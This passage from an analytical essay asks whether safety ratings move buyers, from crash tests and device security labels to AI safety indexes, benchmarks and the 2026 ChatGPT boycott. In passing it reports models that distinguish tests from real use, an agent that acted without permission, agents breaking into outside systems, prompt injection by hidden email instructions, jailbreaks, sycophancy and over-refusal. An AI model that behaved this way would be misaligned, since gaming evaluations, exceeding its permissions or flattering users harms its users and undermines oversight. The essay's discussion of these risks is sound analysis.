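A large organisation can make a rating a condition of purchase. The Australian government decided in 2011 to buy only passenger cars with five stars from ANCAP, the crash-test programme for Australia and New Zealand. From July 2012 it also required at least four stars for light commercial vehicles. ANCAP's chair said at the time that fleets, which include many government vehicles, made up around half of new vehicle sales in Australia and so influenced the production of all vehicles.

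The government later added a limit on how old a rating could be. In 2024, ANCAP counted 58 models on sale with five-star ratings from the previous three years, so buyers still had plenty of choice. Australian governments at all levels buy 34,500 new vehicles a year. Many are eventually sold second-hand, so private drivers who never looked up a crash test also get safer cars.

Global NCAP, which promotes crash testing worldwide, has urged all fleet managers to choose five-star cars and names the mining company BHP Billiton and the Swedish government as early adopters. Sweden's policy draws on Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. However, Fleet Auto News, an Australian trade publication, reports that fleet buyers in Europe's mature markets are less focused on safety scores.

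Buyers who say safety is a priority don't always make it a formal requirement. In Fifth Quadrant's *Fleet safety*, a 2026 survey of Australian corporate fleets, 69% rated vehicle safety a high or top priority, but only 42% had a formal policy of buying five-star cars. Some fleets without a policy may still choose safe cars, but a carmaker can't be sure of losing their orders if its rating drops. A formal policy makes that loss predictable, so the carmaker can more easily weigh it against the cost of a safer design.

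Individual shoppers' statements deserve the same caution. In a 2010 poll that IIHS cites, 86% of American drivers said safety was very important when buying a car. The 11% rise in demand for an award-winning model measures something different, but it is a better guide to how much business is at stake. Even if shoppers tell a survey that they would pay extra for a secure camera or doorbell, the rise in sales of labelled products could be equally modest.

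The United States announced its Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary security label for connected devices, in July 2023, but it has no sales of labelled devices to measure yet. Under *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024), the Federal Communications Commission rule that set up the programme, the label combines a recognisable mark with a QR code that links to more detailed security information. Shoppers in a hurry could rely on the mark, and more cautious ones could scan the code.

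The programme then stalled. UL, the company in charge of developing the standards, withdrew in December 2025, partly because the FCC's chairman had raised concerns about its ties to China. The FCC appointed the ioXt Alliance to replace it in April 2026. The law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) that the commissioner now leading the work hopes to see labels on products in 2027, but that the security requirements, the tests and the public registry are still unsettled. Geller (2026) reports in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* that the FCC has also asked for comments on the label's design, how companies should renew it and how to check products after they go on sale.

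Manufacturers may hesitate to use the mark. The FCC has suggested that it will give products an advantage in the market, but has not protected companies that use it from lawsuits. If a manufacturer displays the mark and later suffers a security breach, customers could use the mark against it in court. That risk may outweigh the extra sales if shoppers barely notice the mark.

Singapore launched its four-level Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in 2020. A device at Level 1 must avoid universal default passwords, and its maker must provide software updates and a way to report security flaws. Manufacturers self-declare that they meet the first two levels, and approved laboratories test products for the upper two. By mid-February 2026, 870 products had a label, according to *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026), a factsheet from MDDI, the country's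 digital ministry.

A Singaporean official told Cybersecurity Magazine that the government judges the labelling scheme by how many products carry the label, whether they move to higher levels, how many consumers know about the label and how many devices are infected. None of these measures shows whether shoppers choose a labelled camera over an unlabelled one.

Singapore requires every home router sold there to meet Level 1, rather than relying on shoppers to choose secure ones, and the government plans to require Level 2 by the end of 2027. It is considering the same requirement for internet-connected cameras, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. Criminals can take over thousands of poorly protected devices and use them together to attack other people's systems. During one international operation, investigators found more than 2,700 infected devices in Singapore. Owners may never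 notice that their router has been hijacked, so they have little reason to pay for a better one.

Singapore gives manufacturers some reason to exceed the legal minimum by raising it over time and offering higher rating levels to companies that want to stand out. Someone also has to check that products meet the minimum. If manufacturers can declare their own products secure, the government has to catch false declarations after the products are in people's homes.

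### When better protection for the buyer harms others

Crash ratings mostly measure the danger to people inside the car. Heavier cars protect their occupants better in a collision but are more dangerous to everyone else. Duong and Scott cite earlier studies in which an extra 1,000 pounds (about 450 kilograms) raised the risk of death in the other vehicle by up to 47%. Their own estimate, from newer cars, is about 31%.

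The current ratings mostly don't account for a car's weight. The standard frontal test drives a car into a fixed barrier, which resembles a crash with another car of the same weight. NHTSA therefore tells people to compare overall scores only between cars of the same class and within 250 pounds of each other. A buyer can't tell from the stars whether a small five-star car is as safe for its driver as a large four-star one.

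Duong and Scott calculated what would happen if the ratings included weight and so described the buyer's own risk more accurately. Heavy cars would score better and sell more, endangering people in lighter cars and giving them a reason to buy heavier ones too. For every 100 pounds added to the average car on the road, new buyers would choose a car about 7 pounds heavier. The immediate cost of the additional road deaths could be as much as $215 million. A less informative rating may therefore be better for road users as a whole.

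Assistants could create a similar conflict. A rating based only on how well an assistant serves and protects its user might favour one that helps with anything, including writing a convincing scam email. Drivers have at least some reason to fear heavy cars, but a scammer has no reason to fear his own assistant, so few buyers may act on a separate score for harm to others.

### Conditions for a rating to work

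Safety ratings seem most likely to move buyers when they give a simple grade at the moment of choice, concern harm to the buyer, and cover a product with real alternatives. This is an inference from a few markets that differ in many other ways, and no experiment has varied these conditions one at a time. Nor do these conditions guarantee that buyers will respond. The Jeep Patriot had a clearly bad rating for the safety of its own occupants, and plenty of rivals were on sale, yet dealers reported losing almost no customers.

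Evidence on buyers' need for an alternative comes mainly from health care. *What is a star worth to Medicare beneficiaries?* describes research in which changes in published rankings shifted the average American hospital's non-emergency patient numbers by 5%. People planning an operation often have time to compare hospitals, but people in an ambulance generally don't choose where they are taken.

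Some patients have no good provider within reach, however clear the ratings are. In the United States, agencies that send nurses and therapists to people's homes have had star ratings since the mid-2010s. *Potentially More Out of Reach* (Fashaw-Walters, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) found that the ratings made access to the best agencies more unequal. If a well-rated agency can take only so many patients, people who are better informed or live nearby may fill its places first. A good AI assistant has an advantage here because it can usually take on new users much more easily than a good nursing agency can.

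## Whether buyers can tell which AI model is safer

The accountant would struggle to find anything like a crash test for Copilot. After a few months she will know whether it writes good emails, but much less about whether it is safe. If it misstates a tax rule, she may not notice until an auditor does. The worst failures are so rare that she may never see one, even if Copilot has twice as many as a rival.

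Model safety is therefore close to a credence good, although a user can check a tax answer against the official guidance or notice when the assistant invents a figure. What she learns applies mainly to her own set-up. The same model can behave differently when it can search the web, open files or follow extra instructions from an employer, so a colleague with other settings may have a safer or more dangerous assistant under the same name. She also learns nothing about harm to other people, such as when the model helps a stranger write a scam.

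### How many tests it takes

Suppose one model gives a seriously harmful answer to 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests and another to 2 in 10,000. To tell them apart, a tester has to send each model roughly this many requests:

n = 7.85 × (p + q) / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the two failure rates. The 7.85 comes from two common statistical standards, a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The formula gives about 235,000 requests for each model. At 20 requests a day, the accountant would need to use each one for 32 years.

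A smaller test can easily mislead. If a tester sends 12,000 requests to each model, the safer one would fail about 1.2 times on average and the other about 2.4 times. By chance, the safer model would fail more often in about 18% of such tests, and the two would tie in another 18%.

Marking errors make the comparison even harder. If the marker wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, 10,000 requests produce about 11 flags for the safer model and 12 for the other. The tester would need about 1.8 million requests per model to tell the models apart.

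Testers avoid much of this difficulty by sending dangerous requests instead of ordinary ones. If two models fail on 2% and 4% of those, about 1,100 requests to each are enough to tell them apart. But these tests don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use, which depends on how often people make such requests. The accountant may gain little personally from a model that handles questions about weapons well.

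More requests can't solve every problem either. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so tests may miss a dangerous ability before release.

### What the public ratings grade

Several organisations publish ratings that a worried buyer might consult, but they grade different things.

| Rating | What it grades | Method | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
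| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Nine companies | Seven experts grade evidence in six domains | Anthropic C+; OpenAI and Google DeepMind C; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral F |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | What 13 companies disclose | 100 yes-or-no indicators | IBM 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, xAI 14 |
| AILuminate | Chat systems | AI models mark the replies to 12,000 hidden prompts | Several leading models Good or Very Good in normal use |
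| Common Sense Media's assessments | Products that children may use | Reviewers try the product | Gemini's versions for children and teenagers "high risk" in 2025 |

Only four of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators test how models respond. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence until 3 June, and reviewers then graded each domain, weighting the indicators within it as they saw fit. The overall grade is the average of the six domain grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

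The letter grades also make some gaps look larger or smaller than they are. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C, but OpenAI's score of 2.28 was just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, while Google DeepMind's 2.01 was barely enough for a C. Assuming all seven reviewers graded every domain, OpenAI would have reached a C+ with about three of its 42 grades one step higher. The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in one place in its text.

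A low grade can also mean that a company discloses little. The institute admits that it struggles to distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice and must assume official reports are truthful. This is a large assumption because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that independent testing does not always confirm what developers report. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire. xAI, which had answered for earlier editions, did not, and it fell from fourth place to seventh.

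Some indicators would also matter more to the institute than to a buyer, such as whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. Another is whether the company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which a buyer could reasonably reject and still want a safe assistant.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) grades companies on openness, giving one point for each of 100 pieces of information they disclose on matters such as training data, risk tests and rules for use. IBM scored 95, so it explains a great deal about its model, but the model could still be unsafe. Disclosure helps outsiders check safety, but there isn't much of it. Only four of the 13 companies tested their model's risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM published enough for others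 to repeat its risk tests.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from a harder test, because 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers made others stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

Apple and Microsoft were among those that declined, so two companies that provide assistants by default have no score. Of the companies that declined, one said it was not an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a business selling to enterprises, and a third said its staff were too busy.

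Companies that engaged could contest their scores. On average they corrected or clarified about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by almost 10 points. That increase is larger than the gap between Google and OpenAI, so a company's rank depends partly on how much effort it puts into the process.

AILuminate comes closer to grading the model itself. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* describes 24,000 prompts in twelve categories of hazard. Half are public for practice. MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, keeps the other half secret for the official test, which makes it harder for a company to train its model to pass. The hazards include violent crime, self-harm, privacy and unqualified health or legal advice, so the test covers harm to users as well as to others.

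MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* uses AI models to mark each system's replies and gives the system a grade from Poor to Excellent, overall and for each hazard. The grades are generally relative to the performance of two reference systems, so a high grade shows that a model compares well with others, but not that its failures are rare enough to ignore. MLCommons warns that the number of possible prompts is infinite and that automatic marking adds noise.

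The grades also mostly reflect how models behave with fairly cooperative users. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned Good or Very Good in normal use, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to trick it into breaking its rules. That drop matters little to the accountant, who isn't trying to trick Copilot, but it matters a great deal to people a determined criminal might target.

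Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises parents, rates whole products, which are closest to what a buyer chooses. In September 2025 it rated the versions of Gemini for under-13s and for teenagers "high risk". Google replied that it had extra protections for users under 18 and that the review seemed to cover features those users couldn't use. The dispute shows how much a product rating depends on which version the reviewers tested.

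### Where the ratings disagree

The AI Safety Index reproduces results from other organisations' tests alongside its own grades, so a buyer can compare the two. HELM Safety and AIR-Bench come from Stanford. The last column averages results from six tests collected by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit. These include tests for lying under pressure and for helping with dangerous virology.

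| Model tested | Company's overall grade | Company's grade for current harms | HELM Safety (higher is better) | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | CAIS average (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | B- | 0.96 | 0.86 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | C | C | 0.97 | 0.93 | 42.3 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | C | C | 0.87 | 0.77 | 57.7 |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | F | F | 0.87 | 0.77 | 47.1 |
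| Z.ai's GLM 5.1 | D- | C- | 0.81 | 0.94 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max preview | D- | C- | 0.98 | 0.86 | 56.3 |

Alibaba's model has the best score on HELM Safety and Z.ai's has the best on AIR-Bench, yet both companies get a D- overall. The scores and grades can both be right, because neither company has published a safety framework, a document that sets out how it will manage severe risks. That omission lowers a company's grade regardless of how its model responds to users.

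The tests also give conflicting results. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break regulations or company policies, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Z.ai's model may lead partly because it is too cautious. It scored only 0.46, far below the other models, on the part of HELM Safety that checks whether a model balances harmlessness with helpfulness. But it also refused only 2% of the hazardous virology questions in the CAIS tests. It may be too cautious with harmless requests and not cautious enough with some of the most dangerous ones.

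Grok matched Gemini on both Stanford tests and beat it on the CAIS average, but xAI got an F for current harms while Google DeepMind got a C. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs. The three scores mostly reflect how a model handles text, so they would not measure that kind of harm. The reviewers' judgement seems a better guide than the benchmarks, although a buyer who only wants help with spreadsheets might care more about the test scores.

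Even a single average can hide a problem from buyers. HELM Safety has five parts, and Gemini scored zero on the one that tests for social discrimination. Its average of 0.87 covers only the other four parts, and including the zero would lower it to 0.70. The discrimination test accepts only exact answers, but guessing would normally earn more than zero, so a technical fault is more likely than extreme bias.

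The two company indexes also rank some companies differently. OpenAI ranks ahead of Google DeepMind for safety but behind Google for transparency, so a buyer could find a rating to justify choosing either company.

### Rating an assistant that keeps changing

None of this gives the accountant a grade for Copilot. She could look up the models behind it, but Microsoft buys models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and she may not know which company's model answered her question. An assistant can send different requests to different models, such as a cheap one for short questions and a stronger one for spreadsheets. Its failure rate is then the average of its models' rates, weighted by how many requests each one handles.

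An assistant that uses several models can start failing more often even if none of the models changes, because its failure rate depends on the share of requests each model handles. In an invented example, one model fails once in 10,000 requests and a weaker one fails 20 times in 10,000. If the supplier sends 10% of requests to the weaker model and the rest to the other, the assistant fails 2.9 times in 10,000. If the supplier raises the weaker model's share to 30% to save money, the rate rises to 6.7.

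Suppliers also replace the models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the month before the AI Safety Index published results for Claude Opus 4.7. Different parts of the index describe Grok 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3. The index lists Muse Spark as Meta's model but has no benchmark results for it, so someone who uses Meta AI in WhatsApp has no benchmark results to compare.

Companies don't always say when or how they change a model. Wan and colleagues found that all 13 companies published a log of changes, but at least six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, disclosed no rules for numbering and retiring versions. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Google published the safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 after a significant delay, and that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

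An assistant's permissions can matter more for safety than which model it uses. Suppose hidden instructions in an email deceive one assistant once in 1,000 attempts and another once in 5,000. The first can only summarise the email, while the second can also send clients' accounts to a stranger. Most accountants would be safer with the first, even though its model is easier to deceive.

Tests of chat replies provide little information about this danger. One CAIS test measures how well AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, resist malicious instructions. Lower scores are better, and they run from 41.5 for GPT-5.5 to about 91 for models from DeepSeek and Mistral. Alibaba's model, which leads on HELM Safety, has no score on the CAIS test. The reviewers also mention an incident in which an Alibaba agent acted without permission, though they thought the company handled it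 properly. MLCommons is still developing a standard for agents, according to *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

### What a usable label would need

A label for Copilot, like a safety score on a choice screen, would have to identify the exact version and its models. It would also list the kinds of request each model handles and the permissions that were on during the test, such as reading files, sending messages or spending money. Language matters too, because a good grade in English doesn't guarantee good behaviour in Hindi. MLCommons offers AILuminate in English and French, with Chinese and Hindi in development.

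An employer can change many of these settings, so the public label could cover only the standard ones. The accountant's IT department would have to test its own setup, or at least compare it with the labeled one and examine any extra permissions.

The label should show ranges rather than exact ranks. If an assistant gives dangerous medical advice in 2 of 1,000 tests, its true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 7 in 1,000, so an assistant with five failures might be just as safe.

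The two company indexes come out too rarely to keep a product label current. The AI Safety Index appears twice a year. The transparency index is annual, and its December 2025 edition assessed the models that were companies' flagships in May. This may be often enough to track a company's governance, which usually changes more slowly than its products. But a product label should lapse as soon as the supplier replaces a model, changes the routing or adds a permission. An automated test could then renew the label within days.

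Suppliers would have a reason to call a change too minor to count, so the testers should also repeat a fixed set of prompts every month or so, through an ordinary customer's account, and withdraw the label if the answers shift noticeably. A full retest every three months would catch some changes that those prompts miss. These intervals are only a judgement. More frequent tests would cost more, which might favour large suppliers if suppliers had to pay for them.

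### Effects on buyers

It is unclear whether any of these ratings has changed what people buy or use. The Future of Life Institute says its index is meant to create "reputational pressure", but the index grades companies' practices and doesn't track their customers. The transparency index doesn't track sales or usage either.

Wan and colleagues report that some companies disclosed new information because of the index, and that eight of the 13 now describe how they protect their models from theft. As with the nursing homes, a rating may change a producer's behaviour before any buyer reacts, although a company can disclose more about its security without improving it.

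Surveys of users could help fill the gap, but only if they included questions about safety. Awan and colleagues had people rate nine possible reasons for choosing an assistant, including price, speed and recommendations from others, but not safety. The nearest item was whether the assistant's content policy suited them, and someone could choose an assistant for that reason because it refuses less.

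## Whether AI users switch over safety

Researchers have measured how much AI users say they value privacy, which is one part of safety. Users' behavior is harder to measure, but there was a rare test in early 2026, when a dispute over military use of AI led some of them to delete ChatGPT.

### What people say they would pay for

Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, ran a conjoint experiment with 1,989 Americans. Participants chose between invented AI products that differed in several features at once, and the researchers used these choices to work out how much each feature mattered. The products were for paperwork, studying, wellness, friendship or romance. This purpose mattered most, with practical help the most popular and romance the least. Privacy and personalisation also affected demand, but the way people interact with the AI did not.

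Zou used a similar experiment to estimate how much people would pay for privacy. Each person chose six times between two invented plans. The plans differed in monthly price and in whether humans reviewed conversations, the company trained its model on them, and answers contained sponsored content. Each extra dollar made people about 1 percentage point less likely to choose a plan, and a promise of no human review made them 11.6 points more likely. Zou therefore values that promise at $11.20 a month. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46, and keeping conversations out of training was worth $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, which might include the accountant's work on clients' figures, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24.

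All of these features concern how a company treats its own users. Neither experiment measured what people would pay for a model that gives dangerous advice less often, or one that is less useful to criminals. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) comes closer, with an experiment in which people choose between AI systems that follow different ethical principles, but a principle is much vaguer than a failure rate. Lee and Yang's planned study seems unlikely to settle the question, because the features they list don't include safety either. A direct test would show people each model's price next to its failure rates for harm to users and harm to others.

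AI companies may gain customers by earning trust without being able to charge them more. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey about AI agents for everyday life and work. People who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay something each month, but among those willing to pay, trust did not predict how much. People who trust AI may also like it more, so this doesn't prove that a safer assistant would attract them.

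Stated choices can easily overstate what people would do. People choosing a hypothetical plan don't have to pay for it, go to the trouble of joining, or leave behind years of conversations. They see its features in a neat list and can assume the company will keep its promises. Outside the experiment, more than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on what they typed.

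Ignorance seems to explain this gap better than indifference. People who knew the training policy used an average of 0.34 more protective tools, such as temporary chats, than people who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more. This suggests that safety labels could help, although people who already want to protect themselves are probably more likely to look up the policy.

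People will also pay for such a label. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) simulated an online shop with 610 participants, who could let an AI system personalise their offers at some risk to their data. They then said how much they would pay for a label revealing whether future systems had data security problems, and had a financial incentive to answer honestly. On average, they offered slightly more than the label was worth in theory. But the label was always right, and it concerned only the buyer's own data.

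### The Pentagon dispute and QuitGPT

Anthropic had supplied Claude to the US military and intelligence agencies, but refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow Claude to be used for "all lawful purposes". He threatened to end its contract, worth up to $200 million, and to label the company a national security risk. Amodei rejected the terms, and Anthropic published his statement about the discussions on 26 February 2026.

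President Trump then ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. This agreement also allowed all lawful purposes, but with limits. OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it would run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards, and that it ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. It also said the contract had more guardrails than Anthropic's earlier one. Most users could not check this claim, so even in such a public dispute they had to decide which company to believe.

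Activists had already started a campaign against ChatGPT, called QuitGPT, in January, after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political group supporting Trump. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, more than 17,000 people had by then said they had cancelled their subscriptions or pledged to do so. The Pentagon deal gave the campaign a much larger audience. Users posted guides to deleting their ChatGPT accounts and moving to Claude, and Anthropic had recently released a feature for importing an assistant's memory, which made switching easier.

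### What the app data measured

The best-known figure from the boycott is a 295% rise in uninstalls, reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), an analysis by the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower. Almost four times as many Americans removed the ChatGPT app on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. The share of users who left can't be calculated from this increase alone. For example, if 10 in every 10,000 users normally remove the app each day, a 295% rise would bring that to about 40, or 0.4% of users. People who remove the app may also keep using the website, and deleting the app doesn't by itself cancel a subscription.

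Lee also tracked downloads and daily users in the United States.

| Change from the day before | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | Not reported | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | Not reported |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

ChatGPT's downloads jumped on Friday and then fell, but on Sunday they were only about 6% below Thursday's level. Its daily users fell more steeply, but people who use ChatGPT for work probably use it less at weekends anyway. It had only 2% fewer daily users than the week before.

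Another tracking firm, Similarweb, estimated that ChatGPT's downloads rose rather than fell on 1 March, according to Digiday's *How Anthropic’s Pentagon refusal is paying off in downloads*. It put the increase at almost 4%, to about 312,000, and Claude's at 69%, to about 186,000. But the trackers agree that Claude gained a lot. Sensor Tower put it ahead of ChatGPT in US downloads for the first time on 2 March.

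Claude could grow that fast without ChatGPT losing much of its audience, because ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%.

The dispute was not the only reason to try Claude. Claude ranked 42nd on Apple's App Store before Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT, and it had been in the top ten since. Consumer spending on Claude reached record levels between January and February, according to card data described in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions*. Opinion of Anthropic had also been improving. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) analysed 668,000 Reddit posts about AI companies and their models. The share of posts about Anthropic that were positive rose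 from roughly 20% in late 2023 to 35% in late 2025, and the researchers link the company's strongest releases to its coding tool, Claude Code.

Some people may have deleted ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to AI safety. SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal* notes that the United States and Israel attacked Iran on the day uninstalls peaked, and treats the uninstalls as a sign of opposition to the war. Downloads of Gemini also rose, by 9%, though it had no part in the dispute.

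Surveys of the general population show less dramatic change than app rankings do. The research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked US adults which AI services they had used in the past week. Claude was named by 3.0% in early March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. It was the only service with a statistically significant rise, though the rise would not be significant after correcting for testing ten services at once. The first survey took place after the deal, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. ChatGPT's weekly use also rose that spring, from 36% of US adults in February to 43% in May, according to Edison Research figures reported by PPC Land.

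### Pledges, cancellations and subscribers who stayed

QuitGPT's own totals may include people who still use ChatGPT, because they count sharing posts about the boycott. In early March the campaign claimed 2.5 million people. According to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, that figure included people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott. The count later reached four million, which the campaign based on website signatures, social media shares and app usage data, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

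In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, the organisers estimate that they directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations. The non-profit did not verify the figure, and its introduction wrongly describes the campaign's four million supporters as people who had cancelled. If the estimate is right, about one in twenty supporters cancelled because of the campaign. Those cancellations would equal roughly 0.6% of the 35 million individual subscribers cited in Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*

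Payment records are better evidence of who left for good. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used emailed receipts to follow Americans who were paying for ChatGPT on 31 December 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of the 40,857 who had been paying only for ChatGPT were still subscribed to it, compared with 72.5% of the 2,439 who had also been paying for Claude. About a quarter of these dual subscribers had kept only Claude, 5% only ChatGPT, and roughly two-thirds both.

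ChatGPT lost more of the people who already had a substitute, and many of them had not returned by the end of June. But YipitData's figures can't show why they left. YipitData sorted people into groups two months before the dispute, so the group paying for Claude excludes anyone who first subscribed because of the dispute. People who pay for two assistants are also likely to drop one eventually, regardless of the news. The figures also don't distinguish subscribers who cancelled in January over the price from those who cancelled in March over surveillance.

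Weekly figures would help, because a burst of cancellations just after the deal would be hard to explain by price. But some of those users might still have left because of the war, Brockman's donation, or OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o, a popular older model, two weeks before the deal.

Claude seems to have kept growing after the publicity faded. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that, in card data from about 28 million US consumers, the number paying for Claude rose by about 75% between January and mid-May. ChatGPT was still better at keeping new users, but the gap was closing.

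### OpenAI's amendment

OpenAI changed the deal within days, publishing new wording on 2 March that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The original contract had mentioned only "private information", which, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), could have left the military free to use location or browsing data bought from brokers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

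It is unclear how much customers influenced OpenAI's response. The company could see people cancelling, but after three days it couldn't know how many would come back. It was also answering critics of all kinds, and Axios reports that the agreement seemed in danger unless OpenAI addressed the concerns about surveillance. OpenAI may have been reacting to the publicity more than to any measured loss, much as some American nursing homes improved after the government published their ratings.

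The amendment didn't end the argument either. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled messages had only raised more questions. A ban on "intentional" surveillance also leaves room to argue about data collected by accident. QuitGPT continued its boycott because it also wanted OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to political groups funded by the tech industry. A company has less reason to make another concession if a boycott continues after the last one.

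### Limits of the case

None of this made ChatGPT's answers safer. Users were reacting to OpenAI's conduct, specifically to what one customer, the US military, might do with its models. They could learn from the news which company had refused and which had signed, without comparing failure rates or reading a safety index.

The same users seem to have ignored a change more relevant to model safety. Digiday notes that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training unsafe models the same week Claude topped the app charts. Some new users may never have heard about it, and others may have cared more about surveillance.

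Most ChatGPT users had also chosen it themselves, so they knew how to choose something else. In Zou's survey, 79% of people with a paid ChatGPT plan paid for it personally, compared with 28% of people with a paid Copilot plan. The accountant could be just as angry as the people who deleted ChatGPT, but she has no Copilot subscription of her own to cancel. The boycott is therefore weak evidence of whether people would leave a bundled default.

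A trusted assistant doesn't necessarily get most of the use. In June, three months after the boycott, 59% of people in Zou's survey who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust put Claude higher, but only 7% of users had Claude as their main assistant. Among people who used Claude, 76% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of those who knew of it but didn't use it. Using Claude may have raised their trust, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it.

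### Reactions to harmful behaviour

An incident in which a model causes harm, such as the reported use of Grok to make sexual images, would be a better test of demand for model safety. Grok's share of the app market grew rapidly over the year to January 2026, but a yearly figure can't show whether the images drove people away or attracted some. In the early March survey, Ipsos (2026) found that 3% of US adults had used Claude in the past week, even though it was at the top of the App Store that week, while 5% had used Grok, whose maker later got an F for safety.

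To measure the effect of such an incident, researchers would have to compare the change in Grok's weekly users after the reports with the change at rivals that had no scandal. They would also need to separate people who subscribe to Grok from those who come across it on the social network X, because the second group would have to avoid part of X to boycott Grok.

The intrusions that companies disclosed in 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside systems, are even further from most buyers' concerns. The victim is another organisation, so a user's own assistant can still work well for her. A business customer might react more strongly, because an agent that breaks into someone else's network could also misbehave in the customer's.

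In June 2026, a disputed jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into breaking its rules, led the US government to order a shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest models at the time. The Next Web suggests that the clash helped Claude with consumers, but its card data stop in mid-May, so they don't cover how paying customers responded. People who did rally to Anthropic may have been siding with it against the government, as they had in March, rather than judging whether the models were safe.

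### Users who want fewer safeguards

Some users push companies away from safer models. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other since the original, and many people grew fond of it. An April 2025 update made it so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that many users had complained that the flattery made the model unusable. So people don't welcome every kind of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), though they may object less when it is subtle.

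In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it said reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored the old model for paying customers. Users also objected to a safeguard, which the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September, that could switch them to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model they had picked.

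Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. People wanted to keep GPT-4o partly because of the relationship they had built with it and partly because they didn't consider the newer models an adequate replacement. The posts don't show how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's users, because they come from people who felt strongly enough to use the hashtag, and one person could write hundreds.

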